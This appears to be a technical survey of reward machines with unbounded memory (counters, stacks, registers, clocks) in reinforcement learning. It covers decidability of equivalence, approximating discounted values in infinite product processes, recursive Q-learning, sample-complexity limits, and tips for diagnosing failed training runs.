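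For general pdRMs and one-counter CRAs, a program can in principle find the smallest equivalent machine by listing all smaller machines and testing each for equivalence. With two counters that can be tested for zero, no algorithm can always find the smallest machine. For any task that never gives a reward, it would have to return a machine with one state and no rewards, so it would decide whether a two-counter machine ever gives a reward, which is undecidable.

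### Registers and clocks

Machines with registers combine by pooling their registers. If they only compare values for equality or order, the combined machine has finitely many patterns of values, so a search can decide equivalence, inclusion and compatibility. The number of patterns grows quickly with the number of registers. With equality alone, a machine with three filled registers has 5 patterns, and combining two such machines gives six registers and 203 patterns. If the machines can also add 1 to a register and test it for zero, the limits for counters apply.

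Two timed reward machines can be combined into one that has the clocks of both, and the number of clock regions stays finite. If one version of the mail task allows three time units for the delivery and another allows five, the search finds that a delivery after four units earns the reward only in the second version. The designer must also compare the penalties for waiting, which can differ even when two machines reward the same deliveries.

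These checks rely on the machines being deterministic. If a machine can respond to the same events in several ways, one run may accept a sequence while another rejects it, so swapping acceptance and rejection does not produce the machine's complement.

### Same sequences or same rewards

Most of these theorems concern the set of sequences that a machine accepts, but two reward machines can accept the same sequences and still give different rewards. For example, suppose two versions of the A-B-C task accept exactly N As, then B, then N Cs. The early version gives a reward of 1 for each A, and the late version gives a reward of 1 for each C.

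A designer can use the results for accepted sequences to compare two machines' rewards at every step. A machine has finitely many transitions, so if each gives a fixed reward, there are only finitely many possible rewards. For each reward r, a program builds an automaton from each machine by adding the latest reward to its state. The automaton accepts a history if the last label produced r. The two machines give the same reward at every step exactly when, for every r, their automata accept the same histories. The maze machine gives rewards of 0, 1 or −1, so three tests are enough, plus one for whether the machines end the episode at the same time. This method works for every type of machine above with decidable equivalence. Machines that pass all the tests give the same return for any discount factor. In the A-B-C example, the two versions fail at the first A.

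A designer may only want the total rewards of completed episodes to agree. *Equivalence of Deterministic Weighted Real-time One-Counter Automata* (Mathew, Penelle and colleagues, 2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that can check this for machines with one counter and no silent transitions. These automata multiply the weights of their transitions, and the algorithm decides whether two of them give every accepted sequence the same final weight. To add whole-number rewards, a designer can replace each reward r with the weight 2ʳ, since multiplying 2³ by 2⁴ gives 2⁷. The early and late versions pass this test because both give a total reward of N for a completed episode. They could still train different behaviour, since an agent can collect rewards from the early version without finishing the task.

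With discounting, the two versions give different returns even on completed episodes. When γ = 0.9, the sequence A, B, C has a return of 1 in the early version and 0.81 in the late one. A discounted return is not a simple product of weights, so Mathew and colleagues' automata cannot represent it this way. *Weighted one-deterministic-counter automata* (2023) allows more general automata that can follow several paths through the same sequence and add up their weights, as long as all paths change the counter in the same way. Equivalence of these automata is still decidable in polynomial time.

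A designer can represent a discounted return by making two copies of every machine state. Each path starts in the first copy, where every step multiplies its weight by γ. At some step t, the path crosses to the second copy. This crossing multiplies the weight by that step's reward, rₜ, and the weight then stays at γᵗ⁻¹rₜ. The weights of all the paths add up to the discounted return. All the paths follow the same run of the original machine, so they change the counter in the same way, and the equivalence algorithm applies.

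## Computing values and training when the product is infinite

A robot that has to deliver as many coffees as it collected letters may have only 25 cells to move in, but its reward machine can hold any count. The product of the two therefore has infinitely many states. A designer can still write it down with nearly the same formula as for a finite machine:

p′(⟨s′,u′,c′⟩ | ⟨s,u,c⟩, a) = p(s′|s,a) if the label L(s,a,s′) takes the machine from ⟨u,c⟩ to ⟨u′,c′⟩, and 0 otherwise,

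where c stands for the contents of the counters, stack or registers. A program can also simulate any single step, as long as the machine's silent transitions come to an end. But it can no longer list the states, so a linear program over all of them, or one complete sweep of value iteration, would never finish.

If the environment is finite and known, a program can compute the best discounted return to any accuracy, even for a machine with several counters. The highest probability of ever earning the reward is much harder to compute, and for some machines no algorithm can even approximate it.

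### How discounting limits the search

Value iteration starts from an estimate V of the value of every product state, such as 0 everywhere. In each round it replaces the value of a state x by

max over a of Σ p′(x′|x,a) · [r + γV(x′)].

Suppose two estimates differ by at most d at every state. For each action, the two sums then differ by at most γd, and so do their maximums. Each round therefore multiplies the largest difference by at most γ, which makes the update a contraction. The argument works for infinitely many states as well as for 75, if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. Varricchione and colleagues note that the rewards of a pdRM are bounded however high the stack grows, because they depend only on the machine state, the label and the top symbol. Their definition also allows γ = 1, for which the argument fails.

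After T rounds, the value of a state depends only on states within T steps of it. To find a good policy from one starting point, a program can therefore ignore everything that happens later. If every reward lies between 0 and Rmax, the ignored rewards are worth at most

γᵀRmax + γᵀ⁺¹Rmax + … = γᵀ · Rmax/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and a permitted error of 0.01, this requires 0.9ᵀ ≤ 0.001, so T = 66. A policy that is optimal for 66 steps and then acts arbitrarily loses less than 0.01 compared with the best policy. If rewards range from −1 to 1, as in the maze task, the loss can be twice as large, so T must be 73.

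*Regular Transformations In Sequential Optimization & Reinforcement Learning* (Dohmen, 2024) applies the same argument to decision processes whose states are sets of strings. These processes can simulate any Turing machine, yet a program can still approximate their discounted values. The printed bound has γᵀ⁺¹ instead of γᵀ, which would allow T = 65 in the example above. This is one step too few, because the rewards after step 65 can still add up to 0.0106.

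A computable answer may still be impractical to compute. The table gives the number of steps needed for an error of 0.01, and the number of different memory contents a machine can produce in that many steps. At each step, each counter changes by at most 1, and the stack grows by at most one symbol from an alphabet of four.

| γ | Steps | Contents of two counters | Contents of a stack |
|---|---|---|---|
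| 0.9 | 66 | 4,489 | about 7 × 10³⁹ |
| 0.99 | 917 | 842,724 | more than 10⁵⁵² |
| 0.999 | 11,508 | 132,457,081 | more than 10⁶⁹²⁸ |

With γ = 0.9, a two-counter machine with three working states on a 25-cell grid gives at most 336,675 product states, which is easy to handle. The stack machine needs a shortcut, such as a policy that sees only the top k stack symbols.

### Rewards that grow with the memory

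The contraction argument does not cover a machine that pays out the number in a register, because that number may have no upper limit. Dohmen studies when the discounted return of such a machine is still finite:

- If the rewards grow like a polynomial in the number of steps, the return is finite for every γ below 1. A reward of n at step n gives a total of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for γ = 0.9. The program then has to look 112 steps ahead instead of 66 for an error of 0.01.
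- If a register doubles at every step, the return is finite only for γ below 1/2.
- If a register starts at 2 and the machine squares it at every step, the return is infinite for every positive γ.

Dohmen states that rewards grow either at most linearly or at least exponentially in machines that only add registers and constants. Growth is at most linear if the machine never copies a register, meaning that each old value is used to compute at most one new value.

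Dohmen also writes that the product with a register machine does not have a Markovian reward in general. This is true when the product pairs environment states with machine states alone. Including the register contents makes the reward Markovian but gives the product infinitely many states.

### A good policy without an exact value

Even when a value can be approximated, comparing it with a threshold may be undecidable. For example, a CRA can run a two-counter program and give a reward of 1 if the program halts. Its discounted return is positive exactly when the program halts, so no algorithm can decide in general whether the return is above 0. If the program halts at step 1,000, the return for γ = 0.9 is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. An approximation with an error of 0.01 cannot distinguish this from 0, but choosing a good policy doesn't require that distinction.

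A designer who wants to know whether the robot will *ever* finish must distinguish the two cases. For a machine that gives a reward of 1 once and then ends the episode, raising γ towards 1 seems to offer a way to do this. If a policy earns the reward at step t, its return is γᵗ⁻¹. As γ rises, the policy's average return rises towards the probability that it ever earns the reward, and the best average return over all policies rises towards the best such probability. A program could therefore compute the best return for γ = 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, subtract the permitted error each time, and obtain lower bounds that approach the best probability.

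The program has no general way to determine how close its lower bounds are to the best probability. A reward that arrives after a billion steps has almost no effect on the return unless γ is extremely close to 1. Whether the best probability exceeds 1/2 is semi-decidable, because one of the lower bounds will eventually exceed 1/2 if it does, but the program may run forever if it doesn't. For two counters with zero tests, no algorithm can compute how large γ has to be, because such an algorithm could be used to decide whether programs halt.

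The best policy can also keep changing as γ rises. Suppose a robot collects tokens, one per step, and then spends them, one per step, on a machine that releases a prize with probability 1/2 each time. It earns a reward of 1 when it spends its last token, provided it has won at least one prize. With n tokens the probability of success is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and the discounted return is

γ²ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 − 2⁻ⁿ).

The best number of tokens is 2 for γ = 0.9, 5 for γ = 0.99 and 8 for γ = 0.999. Without discounting, there is no best number because one more token always helps, although a robot that collects tokens forever earns nothing.

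When rewards repeat, the wrong policy can have the higher discounted value even as γ approaches 1. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2023) describes a robot that patrols four corner rooms and earns a reward for each round. A live wire blocks the passage between two of the rooms. The robot can avoid the passage by retracing its steps, or try to repair the wire, with a 1/5 probability of being destroyed. If all four passages are equally long, a safe round takes six passages and a round after a successful repair takes four. Over a long run, the risky plan averages 0.8/4 = 0.2 rewards per passage and the safe one 1/6, or about 0.17. The risky plan therefore has the higher discounted value however close γ is to 1. Hahn and colleagues' agent instead first maximises the probability of patrolling forever, and uses the discounted reward only to choose among policies that do this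 equally well. In their experiment, Q-learning with this ranking of goals found the safe route.

### One counter and a known environment

The product of a finite environment and a one-counter machine is a one-counter Markov decision process. Its control states are pairs of an environment state and a machine state, and each move changes the counter by at most 1, so larger changes require helper states. *One-Counter Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2009) studies how well an agent can bring the counter to zero.

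The difficulty depends on whether the control state matters when the counter reaches zero. If any control state is acceptable, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some policy reaches zero with probability 1. When such a policy exists, there is also one that depends only on the control state, so the agent does not need access to the count.

In many reward machines, the reward for a zero counter depends on the state. The A-B-C task gives a reward when the counter is zero after the B, but not when it is zero before the first A. Brázdil and colleagues give an exponential-time algorithm that decides whether some policy reaches zero in a selected set of states with probability exactly 1, and they prove the problem PSPACE-hard. They leave open how to decide whether policies can come arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it, as they do in the token example.

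They also solve a simpler case completely. Suppose a robot whose battery has unlimited capacity repeatedly chooses among a few routes, each of which changes the charge by a random whole number. The robot has some chance of never running out of charge if and only if at least one route either never loses charge or gains charge on average. Alternating cleverly between routes that only break even on average does not help. A designer can check this condition in polynomial time.

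Brázdil and colleagues show that capping the counter and treating larger values as failures can badly distort the computed probability. In a version of their example, a robot receives one letter per step, and each letter has a probability of 1/1,024 of being the last. The robot then delivers the letters one by one. It finishes with probability 1, but if it starts with one letter and the program counts more than 100 letters as a failure, the computed probability is only about 9%. The same cap would hardly affect a discounted return with γ = 0.9, because reaching the cap takes more than 66 steps.

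*Approximating the Termination Value of One-Counter MDPs and Stochastic Games* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) replaces the failure value at the cap with a better estimate. This estimate is the best probability of driving the counter down without limit if it could go below zero, which takes polynomial time to compute. The probability of ever reaching zero approaches this number exponentially fast as the count grows. The algorithm calculates how high the cap must be for a given error. In the letter example, the last letter eventually comes and the count then only falls, so the estimate at the cap is 1 and the algorithm gets the right answer.

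The method takes exponential time to approximate the best probability of the counter reaching zero in any state. Approximation is unavoidable because this probability can be irrational even if every probability in the environment is a fraction. In 2009, Brázdil and colleagues did not know whether an algorithm could decide if the best probability is at least a given number p.

### One stack and a known environment

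With a pdRM, the product is a pushdown decision process, a Markov decision process with a stack. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis studied these processes in an equivalent form, recursive Markov decision processes, which can call one another. According to Brázdil and colleagues, Etessami and Yannakakis proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy makes such a process terminate with probability 1. No algorithm can approximate the best termination probability within a non-trivial error either.

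These theorems do not immediately cover reward machines. In a general pushdown process, the odds of the next move may depend on the top of the stack, whereas in a product the environment moves without regard to the machine's memory. But the restriction makes no difference, because an environment that only rolls dice is enough to reproduce any pushdown process:

1. Write every probability in the pushdown process as a multiple of 1/N, for one whole number N.
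2. Let the environment roll a fair die with N faces at every step. The label contains the agent's action and the face.
3. Give the pdRM the states and the stack of the pushdown process. Where the agent chooses the move, the pdRM follows the action and ignores the die. Where chance decides, it follows the die and ignores the action. A move with probability 3/N gets three of the faces.
4. Let the pdRM pay 1 when the pushdown process terminates.

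The pdRM is deterministic because the label and the top symbol determine its move. Each roll is independent of the earlier ones, so seeing old rolls does not help the agent. The best probability of earning the reward therefore equals the best probability of termination in the original process. No algorithm can compute or approximate this probability for every pdRM and every finite environment, because it could then do the same for every pushdown process, which is impossible.

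*Recursive Reinforcement Learning* proves undecidability by a reduction from probabilistic automata, which are finite automata whose next state is random. The agent pushes a sequence of letters onto the stack, and the process then pops them one at a time, with each letter moving the automaton. The difficulty arises because the agent must commit to the whole sequence before it sees any of the outcomes. Finding the best sequence is as hard as deciding whether a probabilistic automaton accepts some sequence with probability above 1/2, which is known to be undecidable.

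The printed proof has a gap. To ensure that every run ends, it stops the automaton with a fixed probability at each letter and counts this as a rejection, but it still requires an acceptance probability of 1/2. If the stopping probability is 0.1, no sequence of more than six letters can reach 1/2, so a program could try every sequence of up to six letters. Changing the rewards repairs the proof. The reward becomes 1 if the automaton accepts, −1 if it rejects and 0 if it stops early, and the question becomes whether the expected total can be positive. Stopping and discounting both shrink the expected reward of a sequence without changing its sign, so it is positive exactly when the automaton without stopping accepts with a probability above 1/2. Therefore, even for a single stack, no algorithm can decide in general whether the best discounted return is above 0, although a program can approximate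 that return.

Recursive processes are much easier to analyze if every called process has a single exit, because what happens inside a call then cannot influence where the caller resumes. *Recursive Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2008) relates these single-exit models to branching processes, which describe how populations grow or die out. For single-exit models, algorithms can decide in polynomial time whether some policy terminates with probability 1, and can compare the best termination probability with any threshold using polynomial memory. Policies that ignore the stack are sufficient for these models, but *XPL* (2016) notes that they are not sufficient even with two exits.

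Products with a pdRM rarely have this form. A call corresponds to pushing a symbol and a return to popping it. The exits are the combinations of environment state and machine state possible at the pop. If the robot can be in several cells when it closes a box, the call has several exits.

### Learning with processes that call one another

*Recursive Reinforcement Learning* develops a learning algorithm for these models. In its main example, an agent must complete a computing task at the lowest cost. It can run the whole task for 8 units, or split it into three subtasks, paying 0.5 to split it and 0.5 to combine the results. For each subtask it chooses between two servers. The fast one costs 1 but crashes with probability 0.4, in which case the subtask calls itself to start again. The reliable one costs 1.5, but more urgent work may interrupt it. An interruption earns the agent a small compensation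 and starts a routine that can itself be interrupted, so the stack of unfinished calls has no upper limit.

With a single exit, the value of a call is the value of what happens inside it plus the value of continuing afterwards. If x is the value of a subtask on the fast server, then x = −1 + 0.4x, so x is about −1.67, and three subtasks with both fees have a total value of −6. The best policy uses the reliable server and has a value of −5.3425. The agent needs one estimate for each position and action inside a subtask, however many calls are waiting.

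This simple sum requires undiscounted rewards. With discounting, a slow call reduces the value of everything that follows it, so an agent should finish the call faster when a large reward comes after it. *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* represents discounting as a small probability of stopping at every step and gives every process a second exit for stopped runs, so the model is no longer single-exit.

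With several exits, the agent's best action depends on what each exit leads to. Recursive Q-learning therefore replaces the stack with a list of exit values, one for each way the current call can end. Suppose a call has two exits, with expected future rewards of 5 and 2. The algorithm subtracts the smaller value from both, passes (3, 0) to the called process and adds the 2 back outside the call. A call with exit values of 13 and 10 also gives (3, 0), so the agent can reuse what it has learned even though the stacks differ. When the call ends, the algorithm returns to the calling process's list.

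The exit values summarize the stack exactly, but they are real numbers, so the agent still faces infinitely many possible inputs. The researchers either rounded the values and used a table, or gave them to a neural network. For a pdRM, the list of values can also be long. On a 20 × 20 grid with two working states, a pop could end in up to 800 combinations of cell and state.

The paper proves that the tabular algorithm converges to the optimal values for single-exit models, under the usual conditions on learning rates and exploration. The proof also requires every policy to end the run after a finite number of steps on average. For models with several exits, the proof covers only deterministic models with a learning rate of 1.

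The experiments compared recursive Q-learning with ordinary Q-learning that treated calls and returns as normal steps, using ten runs of each method on three tasks:

- In the computing task, recursive Q-learning quickly found the best policy, while ordinary Q-learning kept switching around a worse one.
- In a cave with infinitely many levels, an agent had to find climbing equipment and get out. The best plan crossed traps that could drop the agent to ever deeper levels. Only recursive Q-learning found it.
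- On a 3 × 3 grid, an agent had to reach the centre with a sequence of moves that forms a palindrome of even length. From the cell west of the centre, "west, east, east, west" works, because the first move runs into the wall. A special action marked the middle and the end of the sequence. The neural-network version of recursive Q-learning solved this task, and an ordinary deep Q-network did not.

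In all three comparisons, the ordinary learner had no information about the stack. The results therefore show that the exit values supply the missing information, but not that they work better than showing the agent the top few stack symbols.

Dohmen tests another way to present unbounded memory. The program writes the whole memory as a string, turns the string into a small automaton and feeds the automaton to a graph neural network, which accepts graphs of any size. In one test, an agent took about 100,000 steps to learn an effective strategy for rewriting formulas such as 3\*3+7+5 in postfix order, 33\*7+5+, using a stack.

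### What a learner can guarantee

So far the designer knew the probabilities in the environment. If the agent has to learn them, unbounded memory adds no unknown probabilities, because the designer still knows the machine. A grid with 25 cells and four actions has 100 unknown probability distributions, whatever the machine's memory contains. According to *Recursive Reinforcement Learning*, if the estimated probabilities differ from the true ones by a total of ε, the discounted return of any policy changes by at most ε · Rmax/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, a total error of 0.0001 changes the return by at most 0.01.

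Dohmen proves that an agent in an infinite-state process can, with high probability, learn a nearly optimal discounted policy from a number of samples that the designer can calculate in advance. The proof works by cutting the process off after enough steps and applying a standard algorithm to the finite part.

No such guarantee exists for the probability of eventually completing a task, even if the machine is finite. Suppose a robot has two buttons. Each press of the first opens the exit with probability p, each press of the second locks it forever with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The specification F exit ("eventually exit") needs only a two-state machine. The robot succeeds with probability 1 if it keeps pressing the first button, and never succeeds if it presses only the second. But for any fixed number of training steps, p can be so small that the robot will almost certainly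 see nothing happen during training and have to guess which button opens the exit.

Discounting removes the problem by making the guess unimportant. If p is one in a million and γ = 0.9, even the right button has a return of only about 0.00001.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved the general result that a learner can guarantee a nearly optimal probability of satisfying a formula from a calculable number of samples only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true. "Reach the exit within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the exit" does not.

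Later work obtains guarantees by assuming more about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) lets the number of samples depend on how quickly a good policy makes progress towards satisfying the formula. *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* assumes known limits on how long runs last and how high the stack grows. If the designer knows that the right button works within 1,000 presses on average, p is at least 0.001 and the robot can find the button by experiment. Without such knowledge, the designer can get a guarantee only by using a fixed horizon or a discount factor, and the agent then optimises something slightly different from eventual success.

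### Diagnosing a failed training run

When an agent fails to learn a task with counters or a stack, the designer should first replay a successful episode written by hand to check that every step finishes and that the machine gives the reward. If both hold, the problem may be in how the agent sees the memory or how training covers it.

- The policy may not see the memory at all, as in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment with a hidden monitor. The agent then takes the same action, or the same random mix of actions, whenever it is in the same cell, even if the right action depends on the count. The designer can look for two moments in the successful episode with the same environment state and different actions. If there are any, the policy needs the machine's configuration as an input.
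- A cap on the counters may be too low. The designer can record how often a counter reaches its cap and then double the cap. If the return or the learned policy changes, the original cap was distorting the task. Bester and colleagues' cap for counterfactual Q-learning avoids this, but a horizon that is too short hides long episodes in the same way.
- The agent may see too little of the stack. Its performance then settles at a steady level below the best possible one, as with the agents that bought soap without knowing how many stains remained. Training again with one more visible symbol shows whether this is the cause. Showing the whole stack is a poor test, because the agent may then fail for a different reason: it meets almost every stack for the first time.
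- Training may never have reached the memory values that matter. An agent that has only seen counts up to 4 has no useful estimates for a count of 8 if it looks up each count separately. It does well in training and fails on longer episodes. The designer can list the configurations that occur in test episodes but not in training. To fill the gaps, some training episodes can start with a larger count already in the machine, as long as the environment starts in a matching state. If the best action does not depend on the exact count, it is simpler to show the agent only whether the counter is zero.
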